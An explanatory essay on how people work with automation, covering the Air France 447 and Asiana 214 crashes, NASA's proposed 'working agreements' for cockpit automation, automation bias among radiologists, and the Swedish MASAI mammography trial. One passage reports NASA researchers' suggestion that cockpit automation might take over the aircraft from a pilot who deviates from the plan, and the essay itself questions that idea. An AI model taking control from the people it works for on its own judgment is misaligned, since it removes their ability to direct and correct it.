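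*Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase* describes six intensive-care units in which nurses checked how doctors inserted central lines, and doctors checked how the lines were looked after. Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. This was another before-and-after study, so the English experience is a reason to be cautious about attributing the fall to the checks. Doctors may still accept mutual checks more readily than checks on them alone.

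In the transformed English unit, the lead consultant instead began by choosing senior nurses as observers, because they would feel confident enough to interrupt. He also had them watch the consultants' insertions, so that the junior doctors could see a nurse checking the most senior people in the unit by the same rules.

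## Cockpit automation as a member of the crew

Airline pilots have worked for decades with automation that they cannot ask for an explanation, as a Michigan nurse could ask a doctor who skipped the drape. An autopilot steers the aircraft, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and both show what they are doing as short codes on a display. Neither is AI in the modern sense, but each does a defined part of the crew's work and can stop doing it at a bad moment. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, the autopilot disconnected without any indication of why, and the crew lost track of what the aircraft was doing. On Asiana Flight 214, in 2013, the crew thought the autothrottle was controlling their speed after it had stopped.

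### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). A few hours into the flight, the captain left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected.

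The aircraft itself was fine, and no display showed a wrong speed for much more than a minute. Under the procedure for unreliable speed readings, pilots should rely on sensible settings for pitch and engine power. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. It then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

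The disconnection was in effect a very poor handover. The flight computers had already rejected the speed readings as inconsistent, but no message said so. The pilots got an alarm and a changing list of consequences: the autopilot and autothrottle were off, and the controls had switched to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. By the standards of I-PASS, the handover lacked a summary of the situation and of what might happen next, and the pilots had nobody to question.

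The pilots worked out part of the problem. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds," and he soon read out the change to alternate law, but neither pilot called for the procedure. This seems similar to United 173, where everyone could say how much fuel was left but nobody said what that meant. The co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise had none of the failure messages that filled the screen on this flight.

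Two other systems made things worse. One was the flight director, which shows crossbars on the main display to guide the pilot's steering. The bars vanished several times and reappeared with a different target, at one point a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars, but it can't be sure.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The warning depended on readings of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers discarded whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A human colleague who objected only when the pilot began to correct the stall would have been worse than no colleague,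 and at least twice the pilot reacted to the warning by pulling the nose back up, which stopped it.

The two men also failed to coordinate. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving his side-mounted control stick. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, but gave no definite target and then went back to the failure messages. Later he took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost at once without saying anything. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, his colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen how it began and did not recognise the stall either.

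Some of this goes back to the captain's departure, when he did not formally say, with both co-pilots present, who was in command. He implied that it was the pilot flying, who had 2,936 hours of experience, although the other co-pilot had 6,547 and a management post at the airline. The more senior co-pilot gradually took the lead, but nobody said aloud that command had changed.

The recordings establish what the pilots said and did, but their thinking is much less certain. The BEA offers several explanations for why the nose stayed up, including stress, a wish to climb out of the cloud and a focus on keeping the wings level.

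### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul, carrying 307 people, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor. The runway's electronic glideslope, which guides an aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent by eye.

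According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has entered. The crew had already entered 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was now well below that, so the engines began to speed up for a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers alone and does not control speed.

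In just over a minute, the aircraft slowed from nearly 170 knots to 103. It should have stopped slowing at 137. At about 90 feet the instructor said "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward, but it was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

Both pilots' displays showed the word HOLD, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. Neither pilot noticed it, nor did a first officer watching from a third seat. Asiana's procedures required the pilot flying to call out the mode he selected, but he did not, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

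They then missed a chance to undo the mistake. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off during a visual approach and then turning the instructor's side back on. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots, but the instructor switched off only his colleague's. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of its investigators, points out that Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention the practice. The crew probably did not know that switching both off would have restored the autothrottle's speed control.

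The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again when the pilot let go. Investigators also asked four Asiana instructor captains how the autothrottle would respond if a pilot pulled the levers back in this mode. James Albright, a pilot, includes their answers in his case study, which reprints much of the NTSB's report. Two captains correctly said it would go into HOLD, one thought it would start controlling speed again, and one did not know. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 said he did not learn that HOLD gave no protection against low speed until Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

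Asiana accepted that its crew had probably caused the accident by failing to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain a safe speed. KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about this feature. The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew, and listed the automation's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. That seems fair. The design might have misled half the instructors, but pilots are supposed to watch their speed on an approach whatever they believe about the autothrottle.

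In the Portland accident, nobody had the job of watching the fuel. The Asiana crew were relying on the autothrottle to hold their speed, and when it stopped doing so, nobody took over. A first officer who could no longer manage the speed would have to tell the captain and wait for an answer. The autthrottle only displayed "HOLD" and required no reply, so the crew never confirmed that they knew it had stopped controlling the speed.

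### Why pilots lose track of the automation

Mode confusion occurs when people think an automated system is in one mode when it is in another, or when they misunderstand what its current mode does. The Asiana pilot made both mistakes. He did not notice HOLD, and even if he had, he might well have expected the autothrottle to keep the speed up. Requiring pilots to call out mode changes addresses the first mistake, but only better training or a simpler design addresses the second.

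On Air France 447, the pilot monitoring read out "alternate law", but the BEA thinks his colleague may not have understood what it implied and may have shared the common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. That belief was close to true in normal law, the only mode in which most pilots ever flew it.

Pilots also struggle to monitor something that almost never goes wrong. Suppose an autothrottle stops controlling speed without the crew noticing once in every 20,000 landings. A pilot who makes 200 landings a year would encounter this about once in a century. The pilot's speed checks would almost always find nothing wrong, while the radio, the flaps and the weather also need attention. The pilots whom Degani and Wiener watched had stopped looking at switches for much the same reason. Telling people to pay more attention probably won't change this for long.

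Rare failures also make warnings hard to believe. The BEA studied other flights that had lost their speed readings, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Airline pilots hardly ever hear a stall warning outside a simulator, so this is different from alert fatigue. When one sounds during several other failures, they may reasonably suspect that the warning is faulty too.

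The amount of noise can also be a problem. On Air France 447, an altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. The button that would have silenced it was unlit, and a lit button next to it cancelled something else.

### What airlines changed

Airlines' main defence is to have both pilots watch the automation. Shively and colleagues apply the Verbalize, Verify, Monitor routine to it, so the pilot flying names a new mode, altitude or speed aloud before selecting it. On Asiana 214, if the pilot flying had said "flight level change" aloud, the instructor would have had a chance to point out that the altitude window was set to 3,000 feet.

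Asiana already had this rule, but the crew followed it inconsistently, so the NTSB recommended that the airline reinforce it. Call-outs can become as mechanical as checklist replies, and they help little when a mode changes by itself. The pilot flying never selected HOLD, so he had no selection to call out, and someone would have had to notice the letters change on the display.

To stay involved on a long flight, crews also write down the altitude, fuel and time remaining at regular intervals and compare them with the plan. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "golden rule" that pilots must understand what the automation is doing at all times. If they don't, they reduce the level of automation step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

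That rule is sensible but would have been hard to apply in these two accidents. On Air France 447, the automation had switched itself off, which confused the crew. The Asiana pilot reduced the automation by disconnecting the autopilot but left the autothrottle on, and that combination was dangerous. For the rule to work, pilots need to know which combinations are safe and be able to fly the aircraft without automation.

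Manual flying practice is meant to ensure this. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. The NTSB thought the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if training had included more manual flying. By then the FAA had issued guidance encouraging manual flying and had required US airlines to include it in training. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering manually from an approaching stall, including at high altitude.

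Pilots have to practise situations that resemble those they may face. The Air France co-pilots had trained for stalls at low altitude, where there is more margin, and they knew the warning was coming. The BEA concluded that such exercises don't prepare a crew for being startled. An instructor can hide when a failure will occur, but pilots in a simulator still expect something to go wrong.

As a further safeguard, Asiana required its pilots to abandon any landing that was not stable by 500 feet. At that height, flight 214 was descending too fast with its engines at idle, but the crew continued. The NTSB noted that this was not unusual, since crews continue to a landing in about 97 percent of unstable approaches. Nearly all of those landings end safely, so experience gives pilots little reason to take the rule seriously.

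### NASA's proposal to train the machine as well

All these remedies require pilots to adapt to the automation. In their 2018 proposal for CRM with automated teammates, Shively and colleagues argue that engineers should also design the automation to behave like a good crew member. They go through the skills airlines teach pilots and ask what each would require of a machine.

They start with two-way communication between the pilot and the automation. Suppose a passenger falls ill and the crew has to choose another airport. The automation can compare fuel and weather much faster than a pilot can, but the pilot may know that one of the cities has a better hospital, which current systems usually can't take into account. The researchers want the pilot to be able to enter such facts, propose a route and have the system work out the likely fuel use, arrival time and risk. The system should also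 show which options it compared and the confidence level of its recommendation.

For cockpit automation, speaking up would mean following a rule about when to alert the crew. Fear of the captain, the usual obstacle to speaking up, doesn't affect a machine, but the captain still has to listen. Shively and colleagues wonder what a machine could do in place of a touch on the shoulder. They also worry about systems that speak up too often, for example by proposing a new route each time the wind shifts. They suggest that the system stay quiet unless the difference in risk or cost passes a set threshold.

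Pilots and automation would divide tasks through "working agreements", which resemble an airline's standard procedures. The crew or airline would set up each agreement in advance, when there is time to think, and use it when needed. An agreement states the goal and who is responsible for each task, and it can include conditions. For instance, the automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, and then need the pilot's approval to continue. An agreement could also shift tasks to the automation when the pilot is overloaded. But if the system shifts them by itself, the pilot may not realise, which would recreate the problem on Asiana 214. Letting the pilot make the change with a button or a spoken command avoids this, but gives the pilot one more thing to do at a busy moment.

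The pilot would remain in charge, with some possible exceptions. If a pilot is incapacitated, or leaves the planned route without a plausible explanation, Shively and colleagues suggest that the automation might contact air traffic control or even take over the aircraft. They don't say how the automation would distinguish a hijacking from a case where the pilot has a good reason to change course but no time to type it in.

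A working agreement might have made the Asiana autothrottle responsible for holding 137 knots and for getting a pilot's acknowledgement before it stopped. An announcement such as "Autothrottle is not controlling speed", repeated until a pilot answered, would quite likely have prevented that crash. Air France 447 is a harder case. A plain message that the speed readings disagreed would have helped, and the computers had the information to produce one, but the flight director was also prominently displaying guidance that was wrong for the situation. When sensors fail, a machine that communicates well can mislead people more effectively, and frequent messages would have added to the noise in that cockpit.

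The 2018 paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. It cites an earlier NASA simulation in which Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2017) had people follow flights from a ground station with and without similar features. The participants preferred having the features and said that they reduced the workload. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that crews catch more errors.

Regulators have not settled on how to think about such systems. In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguished AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person (human-AI teaming) and from more independent systems. It divided teaming into systems that help pilots reach their own goals and systems that share a goal with the pilot and solve problems jointly. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA warned against describing AI as if it were a person and treated it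 as a tool for which people remain accountable. The two positions are closer than they seem, since neither agency made an AI system a legal member of the crew. The FAA's warning is a useful corrective to the NASA proposal, because a pilot who thinks of the autothrottle as a colleague may expect it to notice that the aircraft is about to crash.

### Do people lose skills that a machine takes over?

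Pilots have long worried about "children of the magenta line", colleagues who follow the coloured route on the screen and lack the confidence to fly by hand. Ong and colleagues, who include eye doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London and flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, think medicine is about to have the same problem with AI. They argue from aviation's experience that this loss of skill is predictable, and reversible if organisations act on it.

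The two accidents are weaker evidence of skills lost through disuse than people often assume. The Air France co-pilots had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude. The Asiana captain was making his first visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. Neither crew had clearly lost a skill, because they had had little chance to acquire it. Ong and colleagues call this "never-skilling" and consider it the more basic danger for young doctors. Experienced staff need to keep practising, whereas trainees may need to learn the work first, and Ong and colleagues suggest restricting their access to AI until they have basic competence.

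The comparison with aviation holds best for measurement and practice. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, whereas most doctors face no regular test of their diagnoses after their final exams. The UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease is an exception, as it regularly checks the accuracy of the people who grade the images. A hospital that never measures how well its doctors work without AI can't tell whether they are getting worse. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided work, simulations in which the AI gives wrong advice, and occasional unannounced breaks from the AI.

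The comparison with aviation holds less well for the systems themselves. Manufacturers certify an automatic landing system for specified conditions, including a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. A language model has no such published limits and can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Patients also vary much more than aircraft of the same model, and health care has nothing like aviation's central, well-funded safety organisations. A pilot who lands badly knows at once, but a doctor who misses a small growth may not find out for years, if ever, so a gradual loss of skill would be easier to overlook in doctors.

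The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 after it. Ong and colleagues consider this fall of 6.0 percentage points large enough to affect patients' risk of cancer.

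If the effect is real, a fall of about a fifth within months is striking. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one comparison in a hundred, but the true difference could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

But this was an observational before-and-after study with no control group. The later patients may have been younger or healthier, with fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier and, for reasons unrelated to AI, looked less carefully.

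Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to a system that marks suspicious spots may search less actively when it is off, just as the Asiana crew stopped watching the airspeed that they thought the autothrottle was holding. The habit of searching actively might return within a few days of working without the AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study can't distinguish a change in attention from a loss of skill. Its result is a good reason to run a randomised trial and start measuring unaided performance, but it is too weak to show that AI makes doctors worse at their work.

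Unaided practice also carries a risk in medicine that airlines mostly avoid. A pilot who flies by hand in good weather has a colleague watching and can switch the autopilot back on, but a doctor who does a colonoscopy without AI to stay in practice may miss an adenoma that the system would have marked. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, without risk to patients, but hospitals would need to check that this makes them search more carefully in real examinations.

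## Radiologists reading scans with AI

When a radiologist and an AI both read a scan, somebody has to combine their opinions into one decision. The second opinion helps only if it adds something to the first and gets roughly the weight it deserves. Experiments show that radiologists can give far too much weight to an AI's wrong advice. But in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI under fixed rules found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and needed a little over half as many readings.

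### The arithmetic of two opinions

Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having cancer before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist who is right 70 percent of the time thinks the scan shows cancer, and so does an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. Separately, their judgments give odds of 7 to 3 and 9 to 1 that the patient has cancer. If the judgments are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, the odds multiply. The combined odds are 7/3 × 9 = 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent.

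If the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist noticed, her agreement adds no information, and the probability stays at 90 percent. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating this case like the independent one. The radiologist counts the shared evidence twice and becomes 95 percent sure of something that is only 90 percent likely.

The starting odds of cancer are much lower in screening. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds are about 1 to 166, and multiplying them by 21 gives about 1 to 8, so this radiologist and this AI would usually be wrong even when they agreed that a scan showed cancer.

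Being surer also doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. If the radiologist in the first example disagreed with the AI, the AI would still be nearly four times as likely to be right. It would make sense to follow the AI every time, so the pair would be right in 90 percent of cases, the same as the AI alone. The radiologist improves the decisions only if she is surer about some scans than others, and with good reason. If she is 95 percent sure that a scan is clear and the AI gives a 90 percent probability that it isn't, her view should prevail.

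*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes this variation. The person and the AI each have a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person weights the evidence from each set and adds the two together. With no overlap, both weights should be 1. If the two are equally able and half their clues overlap, each weight should be two thirds. If the AI has all of the person's clues and more, the person's evidence should get no weight. Someone with complete correlation neglect doesn't adjust the weights for overlap.

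For a radiologist who is right 70 percent of the time alone and an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, their formula gives these results:

| Evidence and how the radiologist weighs it | Pair's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Independent evidence, weighed correctly | 92 |
| AI has all her evidence, weighed correctly | 90 |
| AI has all her evidence, but she counts it twice | 89 |
| Independent evidence, but the AI's gets just over a quarter of the right weight | 88 |

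In this example, giving the AI too little weight does more harm than double-counting. Kong and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make a pair less accurate if the person already has most of the AI's clues and ignores the overlap. But by the same formula, a radiologist who is 70 percent accurate, gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap would never fall below about 69 percent.

The researchers estimated the weight in the table's last row from real answers in an experiment called ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, they did worse than the model alone. The data were of little use for studying correlation neglect, because the models' evidence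 overlapped too little with what people already knew. The participants were not radiologists, and both models are now old, so the weight itself may not apply to a clinic.

### Combining opinions or delegating each scan

A hospital could assign each scan to either the radiologist or the AI, whichever is more likely to read it correctly, instead of combining their opinions. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse both approaches and find a weakness in each.

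One way to combine the person's opinion with the AI's uses a record of how often the person mistakes each category for another, then multiplies the odds much as in the first example. This assumes that the two opinions rest on independent evidence. As the AI improves, it tends to detect more of what the person sees, so the assumption fails and the combined answer becomes overconfident.

The researchers tested this on nearly 29,000 classifications of pictures by 145 people. They varied the AI's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matched how often it was right. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined answers. They then used photographs of skin lesions, with a second program in place of the person. When that program was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the AI was given only the photograph, the best-calibrated AI did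 produce the best combined answers. This fits the theory's prediction that better calibration helps when the two have different information, although a simulated person is only a rough stand-in for a dermatologist.

Delegation avoids double-counting because only one party answers. But a program has to choose that party for each scan, which requires predicting where the radiologist would do better. If it could predict that perfectly, it would already contain much of her expertise, and the hospital might hardly need her. If she has information that the program lacks, such as that the patient has felt a lump, it will sometimes send the scan to the wrong party. More training on the same scans can't fix this, since the missing fact isn't in them. One can't tell from this argument how many errors this would cause in a real clinic, because that depends on how often such facts matter.

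### What radiologists did with wrong advice

In most hospitals, radiologists combine their own opinion with the AI's in their heads. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well 27 radiologists did this. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard description of the findings that guides what doctors do next. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all right, which gave the supposed AI some credibility. Of the suggestions for the other 40, 12 were wrong.

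Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category, and RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes:

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right (%) | Correct when the advice was wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
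| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the least experienced radiologists departed from the AI's correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying it. The radiologists relied on the AI too little in some cases and far too much in others, and seem to have had trouble telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 mammograms right, or 70 percent. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62 percent right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent.

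This was a laboratory experiment, so its figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists at work. Sánchez points out that nobody's care depended on the answers and that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate could have made the effect look smaller or larger than it would be in practice. Participants might have grown suspicious of a system that was wrong so often, whereas radiologists have less reason to check one that is almost always right, as with the pilots who stopped looking at switches.

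The table also compares right advice with wrong advice, not reading with AI and reading without it, so some of the gap may come from right advice helping. To measure only the harm from wrong advice, researchers would need to know how the same radiologists rated those 12 mammograms unaided. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, and the figures for very experienced readers come from only five people.

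In an eye-tracking study reviewed by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The lack of a mark seems to have discouraged them from searching, which is automation bias through omission. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

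A human colleague can mislead people in the same way. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Removing the AI would therefore not solve the problem in a hospital where one doctor sees another's opinion first.

Dratsch suggested several safeguards to RSNA, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching radiologists how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The evidence on showing confidence is not very encouraging. In one experiment cited by Nalisnick and colleagues, people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low than when it was accurate. In another, seeing the AI's confidence helped, but its calibration made no difference.

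### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. This finds more cancers than one reading but takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI.

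*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before switching the marks on. If a scan was in the top 1 percent for risk, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and people made every final decision.

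An early analysis covered about 40,000 women in the AI group and shows how sharply the scores separated them:

| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women screened | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists read about 5,000 low-risk scans for each cancer they found, which would take about 100 hours at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed. The table includes only cancers found at screening, so it can't show how many the radiologists missed in each group.

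Across the whole trial, only 7.2 percent of the scans in the AI group scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, or 44.2 percent fewer with AI. Nobody measured the hours spent reading. If the AI's marks slowed each reading, the radiologists saved less than 44.2 percent of their reading time.

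Radiologists using AI found more cancers with fewer readings. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). The groups had nearly the same number of false alarms, 772 with AI and 765 in the other group.

### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Finding more cancers is useful only if it helps the women who have them. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused problems, and treating those is a harm of screening. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

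Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The 12 percent reduction was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. That upper limit was just below the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept in return for a lighter workload, so the AI procedure passed. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of a more aggressive type, but the researchers reported those figures only descriptively.

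They also found that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard double reading, a significant difference. These are percentages of all cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

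Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Chance may explain some of the difference, but most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been found within two years. Some would have been found later, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the detection rate, so the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears.

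The kinds of cancer found are more reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. Early detection probably helped some of these women, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

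The result is still strong evidence that this procedure can reduce radiologists' workload without missing more cancers. It is less certain that other clinics would get the same result, because all the readings took place at one centre, with one AI and one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. They also knew which group each scan was in, although they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

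### Reliance by judgement and reliance by protocol

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists decided for themselves how much weight to give each AI suggestion. The MASAI protocol settled part of this in advance. The AI's score determined how many people read a scan, and a rule determined when readers should look at the AI's marks. These rules resemble the working agreements that NASA researchers proposed for cockpits.

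Under the protocol, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. At least one radiologist read every scan and could use information that the AI lacked. In the early analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 came from symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. If the AI had cleared the low-risk scans by itself, the clinic would have needed another way to act on those symptoms.

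Radiologists also used their freedom to overrule the AI. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in its highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the early analysis, they recalled 189 of 490 such women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by about a third.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score from the start, despite the apparent risk of automation bias. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to make radiologists search harder. This is reasonable because the chance of cancer differs greatly between low and high scores. But the score and the marks come from the same AI analysis of the same scan, so a radiologist who treats a mark as independent confirmation of a high score is counting the same evidence twice. False alarms did not rise noticeably,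 so this double-counting can't have caused many extra ones.

The Swedish protocol probably helped protect radiologists from bad advice, but comparing these two studies can't show that, because the AI in MASAI was real and much more accurate than the one Dratsch and colleagues invented. MASAI also can't show which of its rules mattered. To test whether the protocol helps, researchers would have to give the same AI to two groups of radiologists and let only one group decide for itself how to use it.

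Other screening programmes have used different rules. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of these arrangements, includes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI acted as a separate reader and a high enough score sent the scan to a joint discussion. The radiologists and the AI could not see one another's answers before that discussion, so they could not sway each other. Their readings were still not fully independent, because they all looked at the same image. In MASAI's standard double reading, by contrast, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision.

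*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI in ScreenTrustCAD found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from no difference to 9 percent more. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8 percent. The review calculates an average effect for these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. That seems right, because a hospital could not use the average to predict the effect of replacing a radiologist, assisting one or choosing how many should read each scan.

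Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety may lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI as they get used to it. A 20-month trial can't show how carefully they will search scans after several years, or whether they will lose skill.

### When a pair beats its better member

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a stricter test, checking whether people working with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. They applied it to 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields.

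On average, the pairs did worse. Their performance tended to fall on tasks that involved making a decision and rise on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, the tasks where combinations do best also include those at which people outperform the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong.

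AI can help a radiologist even when the two together score lower than the AI alone. In the last row of the first table, the radiologist improves from 70 to 88 percent with AI, while the AI alone scores 90. Pairing them therefore loses the hospital 2 percentage points if it could let the AI work alone, but gains it 18 if the law or the patients require a doctor to decide.

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the pattern they found holds, more human-AI pairs should now do worse than the AI alone. Their average result doesn't apply to every combination, and later research has done more to explain when combinations work.

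One explanation, from Kong and colleagues, is that the result depends on how much the team members' evidence overlaps and how people weigh it. In their model, someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the better member of the team, so when a team does worse, the cause must be how people use the evidence. They suggest training an AI to supply what people lack, even if that doesn't make the AI more accurate on its own. For mammography, this would mean concentrating on the cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

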